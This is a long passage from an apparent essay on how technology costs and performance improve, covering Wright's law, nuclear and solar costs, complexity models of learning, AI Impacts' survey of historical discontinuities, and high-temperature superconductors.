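At these rates, a tenfold fall in cost takes less than five years for transistors and more than sixty for beer. Milk, which Lafond and colleagues tracked by a measure of performance instead of cost, has the highest learning rate in the table but one of the slowest annual improvements. Its cumulative production grows so slowly that a small yearly gain amounts to a large gain per doubling. A learning rate is therefore of little use to a forecaster without the growth rate of cumulative production.

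Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and singled out design complexity and the need to adapt each installation to its site to explain the differences. In an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging complexity by whether changing one part forces an engineer to change others. A phone will usually accept a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may eventually break. IIT Delhi, where Malhotra worked, adds that highly complex technologies are extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory.

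Besides a simple design, steady improvement requires a manufacturing process with much to refine. Schmidt said that a stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make and so offers little to improve, while a solar module has a simple design but takes hundreds of manufacturing steps, each of which a factory can refine. Someone with an improvement to a power station may have to wait years to try it in the next one. This account fits the known cases well, but Malhotra and Schmidt developed it with those cases in view, so it has not yet been shown to identify in advance which technologies will improve quickly.

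Parts of the same technology can also get cheaper at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer separate the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. They expect onshore wind to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A cost that doesn't fall can keep a technology from ever reaching a threshold. If $80 of the cost of a $100 device is for parts with a 20% learning rate and $20 is for work that never gets cheaper, the device will cost $28 after 10.3 doublings, and no amount of further production will bring it to $10.

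*The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, raises the related problem of what counts as one technology. If two rival designs share the market equally and neither maker learns from the other, each has half the experience that a single shared design would have, which puts it one doubling behind. At a 20% learning rate, each then costs 25% more than the shared design would. Learning may also stay within one country, and worldwide production then overstates the experience behind a local price.

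### Nuclear power

American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 plants in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that construction cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time cumulative capacity doubled. This gives an α of about −1.1 in Wright's formula, so every new plant moves the industry further from the threshold. Planners had expected costs to fall. One international guideline assumed a 6% drop per doubling once a design had passed eight gigawatts.

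An industry average could hide falling costs within a single design, so Eash-Gates and colleagues checked the four standard designs whose total capacity had passed eight gigawatts. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The team traced 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government database lists new safety rules, design changes during construction and low morale among the causes.

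Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that construction costs in France also rose substantially after inflation, despite central planning, standardised reactors and stable regulation. He called this "negative learning". Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures from the national audit office and found a smaller rise than earlier studies had, with signs of learning among reactors of the same size and type. The apparent conflict with the American result may be because American plants with the same reactor model often differed in other ways, so their builders may have repeated less of the same work.

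Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that nuclear construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, but in China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They attribute most of the fall to Chinese firms that replaced imported components, some at half the price, and the rest to steady regulation, cheap state finance and good project management. Replacing imports is largely a one-off saving, which may be why the fall did not continue. Eash-Gates and colleagues had warned in 2020 that independently verified cost data for China were largely missing, and Liu and colleagues worked from public sources, so the Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. If they are broadly right, a learning rate measured in one country can wrongly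 predict whether costs will rise or fall in another.

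## Solar cells, and how costs fall before there is a market

Unlike American nuclear reactors, solar modules (framed panels of connected cells) became much cheaper as production grew. They now cost several hundred times less than in 1980, and most of that fall came while the market was still tiny. Wright's law ties lower costs to higher production, so it is not obvious why a product with so few buyers got cheaper.

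### From Bell Labs to nine cents a watt

Physicists have known since 1839 that light can generate an electric current. By the 1880s inventors were making solar cells from selenium, but these converted less than 1% of sunlight into electricity. In 1954 Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, made a silicon cell that converted about 6%, far more than seventy years of work on selenium had achieved. Fuller had found a way to diffuse an impurity into the silicon, which created a junction just below the surface that separates the charges freed by light.

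For the years before 1954, the result of the budget test depends on what the cells were for. A millionaire in 1950 could have covered a field with selenium cells and run a few lamps, but no budget could have powered a small satellite with them, because a satellite has too little surface. Satellites were also the first real use of solar cells. *Technology (Non)Emergence* (Guerra and Agarwal 2026), a history of the American solar industry, dates the first deployment to the Vanguard satellite of 1958. The satellite's battery-powered transmitter stopped within months, while its solar-powered one worked until 1964.

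The cells were far too expensive for general use on the ground. In 1956 Chapin calculated that enough of them to power a house would cost about $1.4 million. In the early 1970s the chemist Elliot Berman, funded by the oil company Exxon, cut the price from about $100 a watt to about $20, partly by using wafers that chipmakers had rejected. His customers needed small amounts of power in places such as navigation buoys, railway signals and offshore platforms, where a cable or regular battery deliveries cost even more. Uses on the ground overtook uses in space around 1980.

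American government support for solar power grew with the oil shocks of the 1970s and shrank when oil became cheap again. Support in Japan and Germany was steadier. In 1994 Japan began to pay about half the cost of a household's rooftop system, reducing the share as prices fell. A German law of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar electricity for twenty years at a fixed price, initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price. Electricity customers paid the difference. Chinese firms built factories to supply these subsidised buyers. One of the first was Suntech, which Shi Zhengrong founded in 2001 after earning a doctorate in Australia. When European governments cut their subsidies after 2010, China created a large market of its own. It now has about 1,464 of the world's nearly 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global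 PV Markets* (2026).

The solar industry's annual roadmap, ITRPV (2026), puts the average module price at the end of 2025 at $0.09 per watt and the learning rate for 1976 to 2025 at 26%. Manufacturers had shipped 3.1 gigawatts in total by the end of 2003, less than two days' shipments at the 2025 rate. By the end of 2025 the total had doubled ten times, to 3,178 gigawatts.

The 26% learning rate describes prices, not production costs. Factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year at the end of 2025 but shipped only 706, and Chinese producers had spent several years undercutting one another. ITRPV attributes the steep price fall of 2024 partly to this overcapacity. Its measured learning rate rose from 24.9% to 26% over two editions, and some of that rise probably reflects lost profits rather than better manufacturing. Module prices rose by about a cent in 2025 after the Chinese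 authorities intervened. The cost of solar electricity also rose slightly that year, to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*.

Growth in annual installations is slowing too, from 93% in 2023 to about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, when installations reached 698 gigawatts. If they stay at that level, the cumulative total will take more than four years to double again.

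### How a product with few buyers gets cheaper

Under Wright's law, a dormant product seems stuck. Few people buy it because it is expensive, and it stays expensive because factories make so few.

The trap is weaker than it looks because costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, however many units that doubling takes. Going from one megawatt to one gigawatt takes ten doublings, as many as solar needed to go from 3.1 gigawatts to more than 3,000. The early doublings involve few units, so a small group of buyers can pay for many of them. Suppose, as before, that 1,000 units exist and the learning rate is 20%, and that a unit now costs $1,000 to make while ordinary buyers will pay $100. Bringing the cost down to $100 requires making about 1.3 million more units, at a total cost of about $187 million. Ordinary buyers would pay $128 million for those units,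 so somebody else has to pay the remaining $59 million.

Niche buyers can cover that gap without intending to. Satellite builders paid hundreds of dollars a watt, and oil companies would pay tens to power warning lights. For this to work, each group must buy enough to bring the price down to what the next group will pay. A technology with one rich niche and no other buyers before the mass market will stall once that niche is full.

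Where no such group exists, a government can pay the difference, as Japan and Germany did. The total depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody knows in advance. In the example, a learning rate of 10% instead of 20% raises the extra cost from $59 million to about $68 billion. A subsidy that looks wise for solar modules could therefore have been ruinously expensive for a product with half the learning rate.

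The remaining possibility is that another industry lowers the costs. Chipmakers needed very pure silicon, and before 2000 they consumed more than 80% of the world's supply. They learned how to grow large crystals and slice them into wafers, and solar manufacturers used the wafers that failed the chipmakers' tests. Neural-network researchers later benefited similarly from graphics chips designed for video games. But relying on a larger industry can lead to shortages. Around 2006 solar manufacturers began to need more silicon than chipmakers did, the leftovers were no longer enough, and the price of silicon rose sharply until producers had built new plants.

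### What made the modules cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, measured how much these influences mattered. Instead of correlating cost with production, they wrote an engineering formula for the cost of a watt:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of output that works)

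Factory costs include labour, electricity and equipment, and they fall per module as the factory gets bigger. The team filled in the formula for three years, with costs in 2015 dollars:

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Price of purified silicon per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Wafer thickness in micrometres | 500 | 300 | 180 |
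| Share of output that works | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory's annual output in megawatts | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

The improvements interact. Cheaper silicon, for instance, saves less money once the wafers are thinner. Changing one variable at a time and adding up the savings would therefore give the wrong answer. Kavlak and colleagues instead used a version of the total differential from calculus, which divides the combined change in cost among the variables so that their contributions add up to the full change.

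No single factor accounted for as much as a quarter of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Better conversion of sunlight contributed 23%, cheaper materials other than silicon 21%, cheaper silicon 16%, and more economical use of silicon 14%. Larger wafers and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer defective products 7%. This may be why the cost fell so steadily, since a decade of slow progress in one area has little effect on a total that depends on many.

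Kavlak and colleagues then attributed 59% of the fall in cost to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, which they defined narrowly as small gains from repeating routine production. These attributions involve judgement. For example, they credited larger wafers to research, although factory experience may have helped. Still, even with generous reassignments, Wright's original picture of workers getting better at a task explains little of the fall in solar module costs.

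Sales still matter, since firms pay for research and bigger factories when they expect to sell more. If private firms did half of the effective research, policies that stimulated the market account for about 60% of the fall in cost. If private research achieved nothing, which Kavlak and colleagues consider unlikely, the share is still about a third. They also estimate that at most 23% of the savings came from outside the solar industry, mostly from chipmaking. By this estimate, borrowing from other industries helped substantially but was not the main cause of the fall.

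These percentages are shares of the fall in dollars, so they mostly reflect the early years. Of the $28 fall between 1980 and 2012, $25 came before 2001. Larger factories contributed 8% of the saving up to 2001 and 36% afterwards. The later figures are a better guide to what drove the price war of the 2010s.

Martin Green, whose laboratory in Sydney trained Shi Zhengrong, objects to the whole approach. In Green (2019), *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, he argues that it misses chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an engineering formula can show that bigger factories saved money without explaining why somebody built them in Wuxi. But if Green is right, the smooth fall in cost is partly an accident of history, and a similar technology with worse luck might not have had one.

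### Two kinds of cell at similar prices

For most of this time, silicon had a rival in thin-film cells, whose light-absorbing layer is made from compounds such as cadmium telluride and is far thinner than a silicon wafer. These cells need less material, and many engineers expected them to win. Guerra and Agarwal followed both technologies in the United States from 1956 to 2020, using company histories, industry reports and records of public grants.

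For decades silicon and thin-film solar cells looked evenly matched. New producers of both began to arrive in large numbers in the mid-1990s, and the number of producers peaked at 54 for silicon and 59 for thin film. Universities received more public research money for thin film than for silicon. In the 2010s electricity from thin film was slightly cheaper than electricity from silicon, and by about 2012 both cost roughly the same as electricity from fossil fuels. Yet silicon made up 91% of American solar sales by the end of the period, and thin film now has about 2% of the world market.

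Guerra and Agarwal trace the difference to suppliers. Silicon producers could draw on the chip industry's mature supply chain and buy standard machines from equipment makers. Thin film came in several chemical variants, each needing its own machines, so a producer had to develop equipment with a partner for its own use alone. When demand took off around 2010 and customers wanted huge volumes with proven reliability, silicon firms could expand quickly but thin-film firms could not. Business failures widened the gap. Half of the silicon manufacturers that left the business passed their factories to others in the solar industry, but fewer than a fifth of the departing thin-film manufacturers did, and the industry lost much of what those firms had learned.

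The study covers two technologies in one country, and a narrative can't rule out other explanations. Cheap Chinese silicon modules reached American buyers at a bad time for thin film, and might have beaten it even if the equipment had been ready. Still, the finding agrees with the history of lithography, where better machines that lacked suitable masks and resists often failed to take over. It also gives forecasters a reason to be cautious about the curve model, because thin film's cost crossed the threshold in the same years as silicon's, yet the technology remained marginal.

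### Does making more cause the fall in cost?

Lower prices raise sales. Cost and production would therefore move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from producing, and a learning rate computed from the two could be an illusion. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, set out the problem in a small model. Suppose cost falls at rate m each year for reasons that have nothing to do with production, and also falls with experience according to Wright's exponent α. Demand grows at rate d for its own reasons, and by a further ε per cent for each one per cent fall in price. An analyst who fits Wright's law to the resulting data will not find α. The measured exponent will be

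(m + αd) ÷ (mε + d)

When α is zero, production has no effect on cost. But if m and d are both 5% a year and ε is 1, the measured exponent is still 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29%. The analyst would report one of the fastest learning rates on record when the true rate is zero. Under ordinary conditions the error is in this direction, so published learning rates are more likely to be too high than too low. This matters most to anyone planning a subsidy, because buying more of such a product would not make it cheaper.

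Analysts can try to separate the two causes by including both the date and cumulative production in the calculation. This fails with most data because the two variables rise together. Separating the causes requires a period in which production soared and then collapsed for reasons unrelated to price.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies this question using American war production. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed to fight. An official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later levelled off and fell. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling.

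The team assembled three sets of records and estimated how far costs fell with experience and how far they fell simply with time. The learning rates below follow from their estimates:

| Records | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
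| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

On average, experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Nordhaus was right that simple learning rates are too high, but experience still had an effect after accounting for time, so ordering more of a product does make it cheaper.

The evidence is strongest for labour hours. With contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the War Department is allowed its own time trend, although the margin of error is then wide enough to include the original estimate. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much firms had produced before the war. Changing the guess usually gave time a larger share, but no plausible guess took it above about 70%. The wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas solar modules changed greatly between 1980 and 2025. "Time"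 here covers improvement from any source other than a product's own output, including new machinery and extensive military research, so the wartime rate may not apply in peacetime.

The result makes the outlook when production stops less pessimistic than Wright's law implies. Under Wright's law, the earlier product whose factories close halfway to the threshold never reaches it, while under Moore's law it does so after 16 years. If half of the decline continues without production, it takes about 32 years.

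### Improvement before the first sale

Some technologies improve before anybody sells them. In *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (2015), Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee examined 13 such cases, among them transistors made from organic materials. In each, cost or performance improved substantially without any commercial production, so Wright's law cannot explain the improvements.

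Funk and Magee name three ways that deliberate research improves a technology. Scientists create new materials that better exploit a physical effect, change the process that makes a material, or shrink a device's features. Solar cells provide examples of all three, some from before they had a market and some from after. Cadmium telluride was a new material, Fuller's diffusion method was a new process, and wafers became almost two-thirds thinner between 1980 and 2012. These kinds of improvement continue after sales begin, which fits the large share of the cost decline that Kavlak and colleagues attribute to research.

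Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved rapidly, so their cases show that progress without sales is possible but not that it is common. A laboratory record also differs from a saleable product, because researchers may report the best of a hundred samples, while a factory needs nearly all of its output to work. Even so, once a working device exists, forecasters can plot such records during the years when the technology has no price.

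For solar power, the Bell Labs discovery of 1954 supplied that device. Nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the record of selenium cells. It made solar power possible, but solar power did not matter until costs had fallen far enough, which in the United States took until about 2012. Cells went from expensive on the Vanguard satellite to cheap today without another discovery on the scale of 1954. If Bell Labs had failed, thin-film researchers might have supplied a different starting point, since they made their own breakthrough in the same year with a cell of copper sulphide and cadmium sulphide.

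## How sudden arrivals and steady curves combine in the historical record

Solar power needed a discovery in 1954 and then almost sixty years of falling costs, so each model explains part of its history. Other technologies are harder to divide this way, because a record that stays flat for years and then jumps does not always mean that somebody found a missing part. Ordinary trial and error can produce a smooth cost curve for one product and a stepped one for another. A technology can also arrive suddenly after everything about it has improved smoothly for years.

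### How trial and error produces both patterns

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, wanted to explain why costs so often follow Wright's law, and why some products improve more steadily than others. Their model treats a product as n components, which may be physical parts or steps in a factory process. The product's cost is the sum of theirs. The imaginary engineers know nothing about the product and learn nothing from experience. They repeat the same four steps:

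1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it. Together with the one just picked, they form a cluster of d components.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if the cluster as a whole is now cheaper. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest product has one component, whose cost starts at 1. Each attempt draws a new cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the current cost is c, the chance of drawing a lower one is also c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. The average change per attempt is therefore −c²/2, and in the long run cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. On average, each success cuts the cost by the same percentage but takes longer to find, so a plot of cost against attempts eventually follows a straight line on logarithmic scales.

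The number d, which McNerney and colleagues call the connectivity, slows this down. Suppose every component's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If d is 1, one attempt in ten succeeds. If d is 3, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. Once the costs have halved again, success is twice as rare if d is 1 and eight times as rare if d is 3. In general, Wright's exponent is

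α = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in this example. With γ at 1, the formula gives:

| Connectivity (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall (made so far = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 29% | 100 |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 16% | 10,000 |

The familiar learning rate of about 20% corresponds to a γd of 3. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a product with thirty components eventually improves as fast as one with ten, although it takes longer to reach that rate. This fits Malhotra and Schmidt's observation that products get cheaper slowly when changing one part forces changes in others.

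### Bottlenecks and staircases

In real products, some parts are connected to more parts than others are. Suppose that a new engine would force changes in three other parts, while a new fuel pump would affect only the pump and the engine. The engine's cost can then fall more easily through a redesign of the pump and engine together. How easily each component's cost can fall therefore depends on the size of the smallest cluster that includes it. The component whose smallest cluster is largest becomes the bottleneck, and the size of that cluster, which McNerney and colleagues write as d*, replaces d in the formula. With d*, the formula gave the right long-run rate in every design they simulated.

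They simulated three designs with seven components each, 50,000 times per design. In one design, four components tied as the slowest to improve, and each could improve as one of a pair. These four came to make up most of the cost, but an improvement in any one of them changed the total only a little, so the cost fell steadily. In another design, one component could improve only in a cluster of four, while the next slowest could improve in a pair. The slowest component soon accounted for nearly all the cost. The total stayed flat for long stretches, because attempts on that component almost always failed, and dropped sharply when one succeeded. After a drop, the other components made up more of the cost, and because they were easier to improve, for a while the total fell faster than its long-run rate.

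Runs of the staircase design also diverged widely, although only the random draws differed. A historian sees only one run, so if a real product has a single bottleneck, its past record may be a poor guide to its underlying rate of improvement.

Every component in the additive cost model works from the beginning, so a buyer with unlimited money could have had the product at any date. Its cost can still fall in steps, so a long flat stretch in a cost record is weak evidence for the missing-component model. The additive model doesn't cover a device that fails completely until some part arrives, because such a device has no cost to add up.

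McNerney and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real engineers learn from earlier attempts, and they often redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another, whereas the model keeps the design fixed. Nobody can measure γ independently or count attempts directly, so analysts have to use a substitute such as cumulative production, research spending or time. Choosing a substitute brings back the question of whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right.

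The main prediction, that entangled designs improve more slowly, has some support. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, describe performance as improving roughly exponentially within each field of technology, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. They attribute much of the variation to interactions between components, and draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that carry power. In these machines, a component that supplies energy has to match the one that receives it, single parts have to do several jobs to save space, and side effects such as waste heat or corroding electrodes need separate fixes. Chips are easier to divide into independent blocks. A later empirical study, *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found that such interactions slow improvement.

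### When a smooth trend meets a threshold

Until 1919 ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The first regular steamship services, in the late 1830s, took more than ten days, and by the 1870s ships took about six days, according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was around four times that of the fastest liner. The research group AI Impacts calculates that ships would have needed 351 more years to improve that much at their earlier rate.

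Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* how such a jump could come from gradual progress. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further over the next sixteen years, but none of that progress affected the record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range became long enough, sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in the record at once.

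The budget test is misleading here, as it was for the robot that folds shirts badly. In 1910 no amount of money would have bought a non-stop flight across the Atlantic, but the obstacle was the aeroplane's range, which was growing from year to year.

The figure of 351 years depends on the trend that AI Impacts chose for comparison, which goes back to the age of sail, when ships improved very slowly. Between the late 1830s and the 1870s, steamships improved much faster. At that pace, they would have become four times as fast in roughly a century or less, but the jump is large by either measure.

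With the intercontinental missile, the required range itself dictated a high speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, an object launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of

R = v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a launch speed of about five kilometres a second, which gives it a forward speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record at the time, the Lockheed Constellation, had crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. So the first ballistic missile able to make the trip had to be more than twenty times as fast as anything before it.

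The Soviet Union first successfully tested its R-7 missile in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the missile's speed at roughly 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The speed is uncertain, but the jump must have exceeded a century of progress. A smaller jump would mean a forward speed below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow comes down within 300 kilometres.

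Grace points out that somebody who followed rockets could have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed at which a rocket can cross an ocean. The jump was not inevitable, because if rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, aircraft might have reached similar speeds by the time rockets had the range. But somebody who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning. A forecaster in this position needs to find and plot the quantity that keeps the new technology out of use.

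### Products that wait and then improve

Two research groups have tried to count how often technologies improve in steps. Sood and colleagues proposed the Step And Wait model, which describes performance as flat periods broken by irregular rises. They tracked the best product on sale each year in 25 technologies, using one measure per market, such as lumens per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step, so most of their steps would not be abrupt departures from a trend.

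The model estimates how large a technology's next rise will be and how long it will take to come. It uses the technology's own history and, because that is often short, the histories of the other technologies too. It can also take account of background variables, such as the year a technology went on sale and the number of its rivals. To test it, Sood and colleagues set aside the last five years of each series, predicted them from the earlier years, and did the same with eight other methods. The table shows the median error in the logarithm of performance:

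| Method | Without background variables | With background variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Assume no change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta (irregular steps) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass (S-curve) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz (S-curve) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (irregular steps) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.55 |

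An error of 0.13 means a typical forecast was off by about 14%, and an error of 0.30 means it was off by about 35%. On a second measure, which scales each error to the technology's level of performance, Step And Wait with background variables merely tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves.

The second-best method without background variables assumed that nothing would change for five years. This suggests that Step And Wait won largely because it correctly predicted periods without improvement. Step And Wait had no measurable error for five of the technologies, including arc lamps and ordinary batteries, presumably because their performance stayed flat. For light-emitting diodes and laser printers, which improved a great deal, its forecasts were off by a factor of about four on average. It was much worse at predicting when a long wait would end, which matters most for forecasting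 dormant technologies.

The model's average wait between improvements also varied widely. For example, it was almost twenty years for incandescent lamps and just over one year for magnetic storage. When waits are as short as a year, a series of steps is hard to distinguish from a smooth curve. Step And Wait can describe both patterns, so its success is not evidence that most technologies improve in big jumps.

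### A search for large jumps

AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for jumps, to learn whether AI might improve abruptly. Its researchers examined 37 trends by Grace's count, or 38 according to the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

They measured a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new product brings it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, and the jump is 95 years. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to mean anything, and AI Impacts called the jump "robust" if it was. Columbus's second Atlantic voyage, for instance, came out as a jump of 1,465 years because he had sailed so slowly on his first, but it did not make the final list. These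 ten events did:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
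| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

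About 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend. But they were rare, occurring about once per thousand years of a trend's history.

AI Impacts treats its 32% figure as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general make such jumps, because technologies that nobody remembers as dramatic had little chance of being included. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, which they gathered by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching images for graphs with sudden rises. Within each area, they then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. However, they studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them,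 which would make the rate too low.

The sizes of the jumps are also uncertain, because they depend on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any previous ship, and AI Impacts puts it 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing steadily or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and compared with a curve of that shape, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

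### Why the counts and the smooth curves disagree

Nagy and colleagues fitted smooth curves to 62 technologies with some success, while Sood and colleagues and AI Impacts found steps and jumps. They disagree mostly because they measured different things.

Nagy and colleagues used the cost or price of an industry's output, which averages over many products and factories. Sood and colleagues tracked the best product on sale, which changes only when someone launches a better one. If ten factories make the same product for $100 each, and each year a different one installs a new process that halves its costs, the industry's average cost falls by $5 a year and reaches $50 after ten years. The average declines steadily even though each factory's cost falls only once.

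Averaging also happens inside a product. In McNerney and colleagues' model, cost falls steadily when several components are bottlenecks. Solar modules are an example, since no single factor accounted for as much as a quarter of their fall in cost. A bridge's span or the altitude a gun's shell reaches is not an average, so one unusual design can change it a lot.

AI Impacts' own results support this. Its researchers separated measures of a technology's main purpose, or something close to it, from measures of features that are desirable but secondary. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while trends in how well products did their job averaged 0.3. The second group had only six trends, so the exact ratio means little, but several of the ten largest jumps were in things that few people needed. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo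 holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was so inaccurate that it could hit only targets the size of a city.

Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on the measure. The first Atlantic cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. That was far quicker than a ship, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea, so the cable brought no progress in the speed of sending long documents. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper for the same explosive power. Dormancy ends when a technology becomes worth using, so cost and usefulness are better guides to when it ends than records for a single feature.

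The two groups that counted steps also define a step differently. AI Impacts' method does not count a jump when a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, because the technology has only caught up with its trend. Sood and colleagues would count that as one long wait and one large step. Both descriptions are correct, but a smooth curve can fit the same history well over the long run.

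Finally, large jumps may be too rare to appear in Nagy and colleagues' data. Their 62 series covered between 10 and 39 years each, perhaps 1,500 years altogether. At AI Impacts' rate of one large jump per thousand years, they would contain one or two. The true rate may be higher in modern times, since most of the jumps came after 1800, or lower, since the researchers chose trends that looked abrupt. Smooth curves could therefore fit those 62 technologies well even if very large jumps occasionally happen. The data also begin only once a product is selling, so they don't rule out a sudden arrival before then.

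### Superconductors

A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury in 1911, had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years physicists found materials that worked at gradually higher temperatures, but none reached 30 K. A theory published in 1957 appeared to rule out superconductivity much above 30 K.

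In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at 35 K in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, a kind of material where nobody had expected it. The following year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 K. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so the 58 K increase equaled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate, which AI Impacts' table lists as a jump of 140 years. The new material could also superconduct when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 K.

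Superconductors of this kind fit the missing-component model unusually well. The ingredients were on sale long before 1986, but a rich buyer could not have ordered the material because nobody knew that the combination would work. The discovery also opened up a new family of materials in which ordinary trial and error worked much faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 K to 5.7 K a year, as physicists tried one copper compound after another. By 1993 they had passed 130 K.

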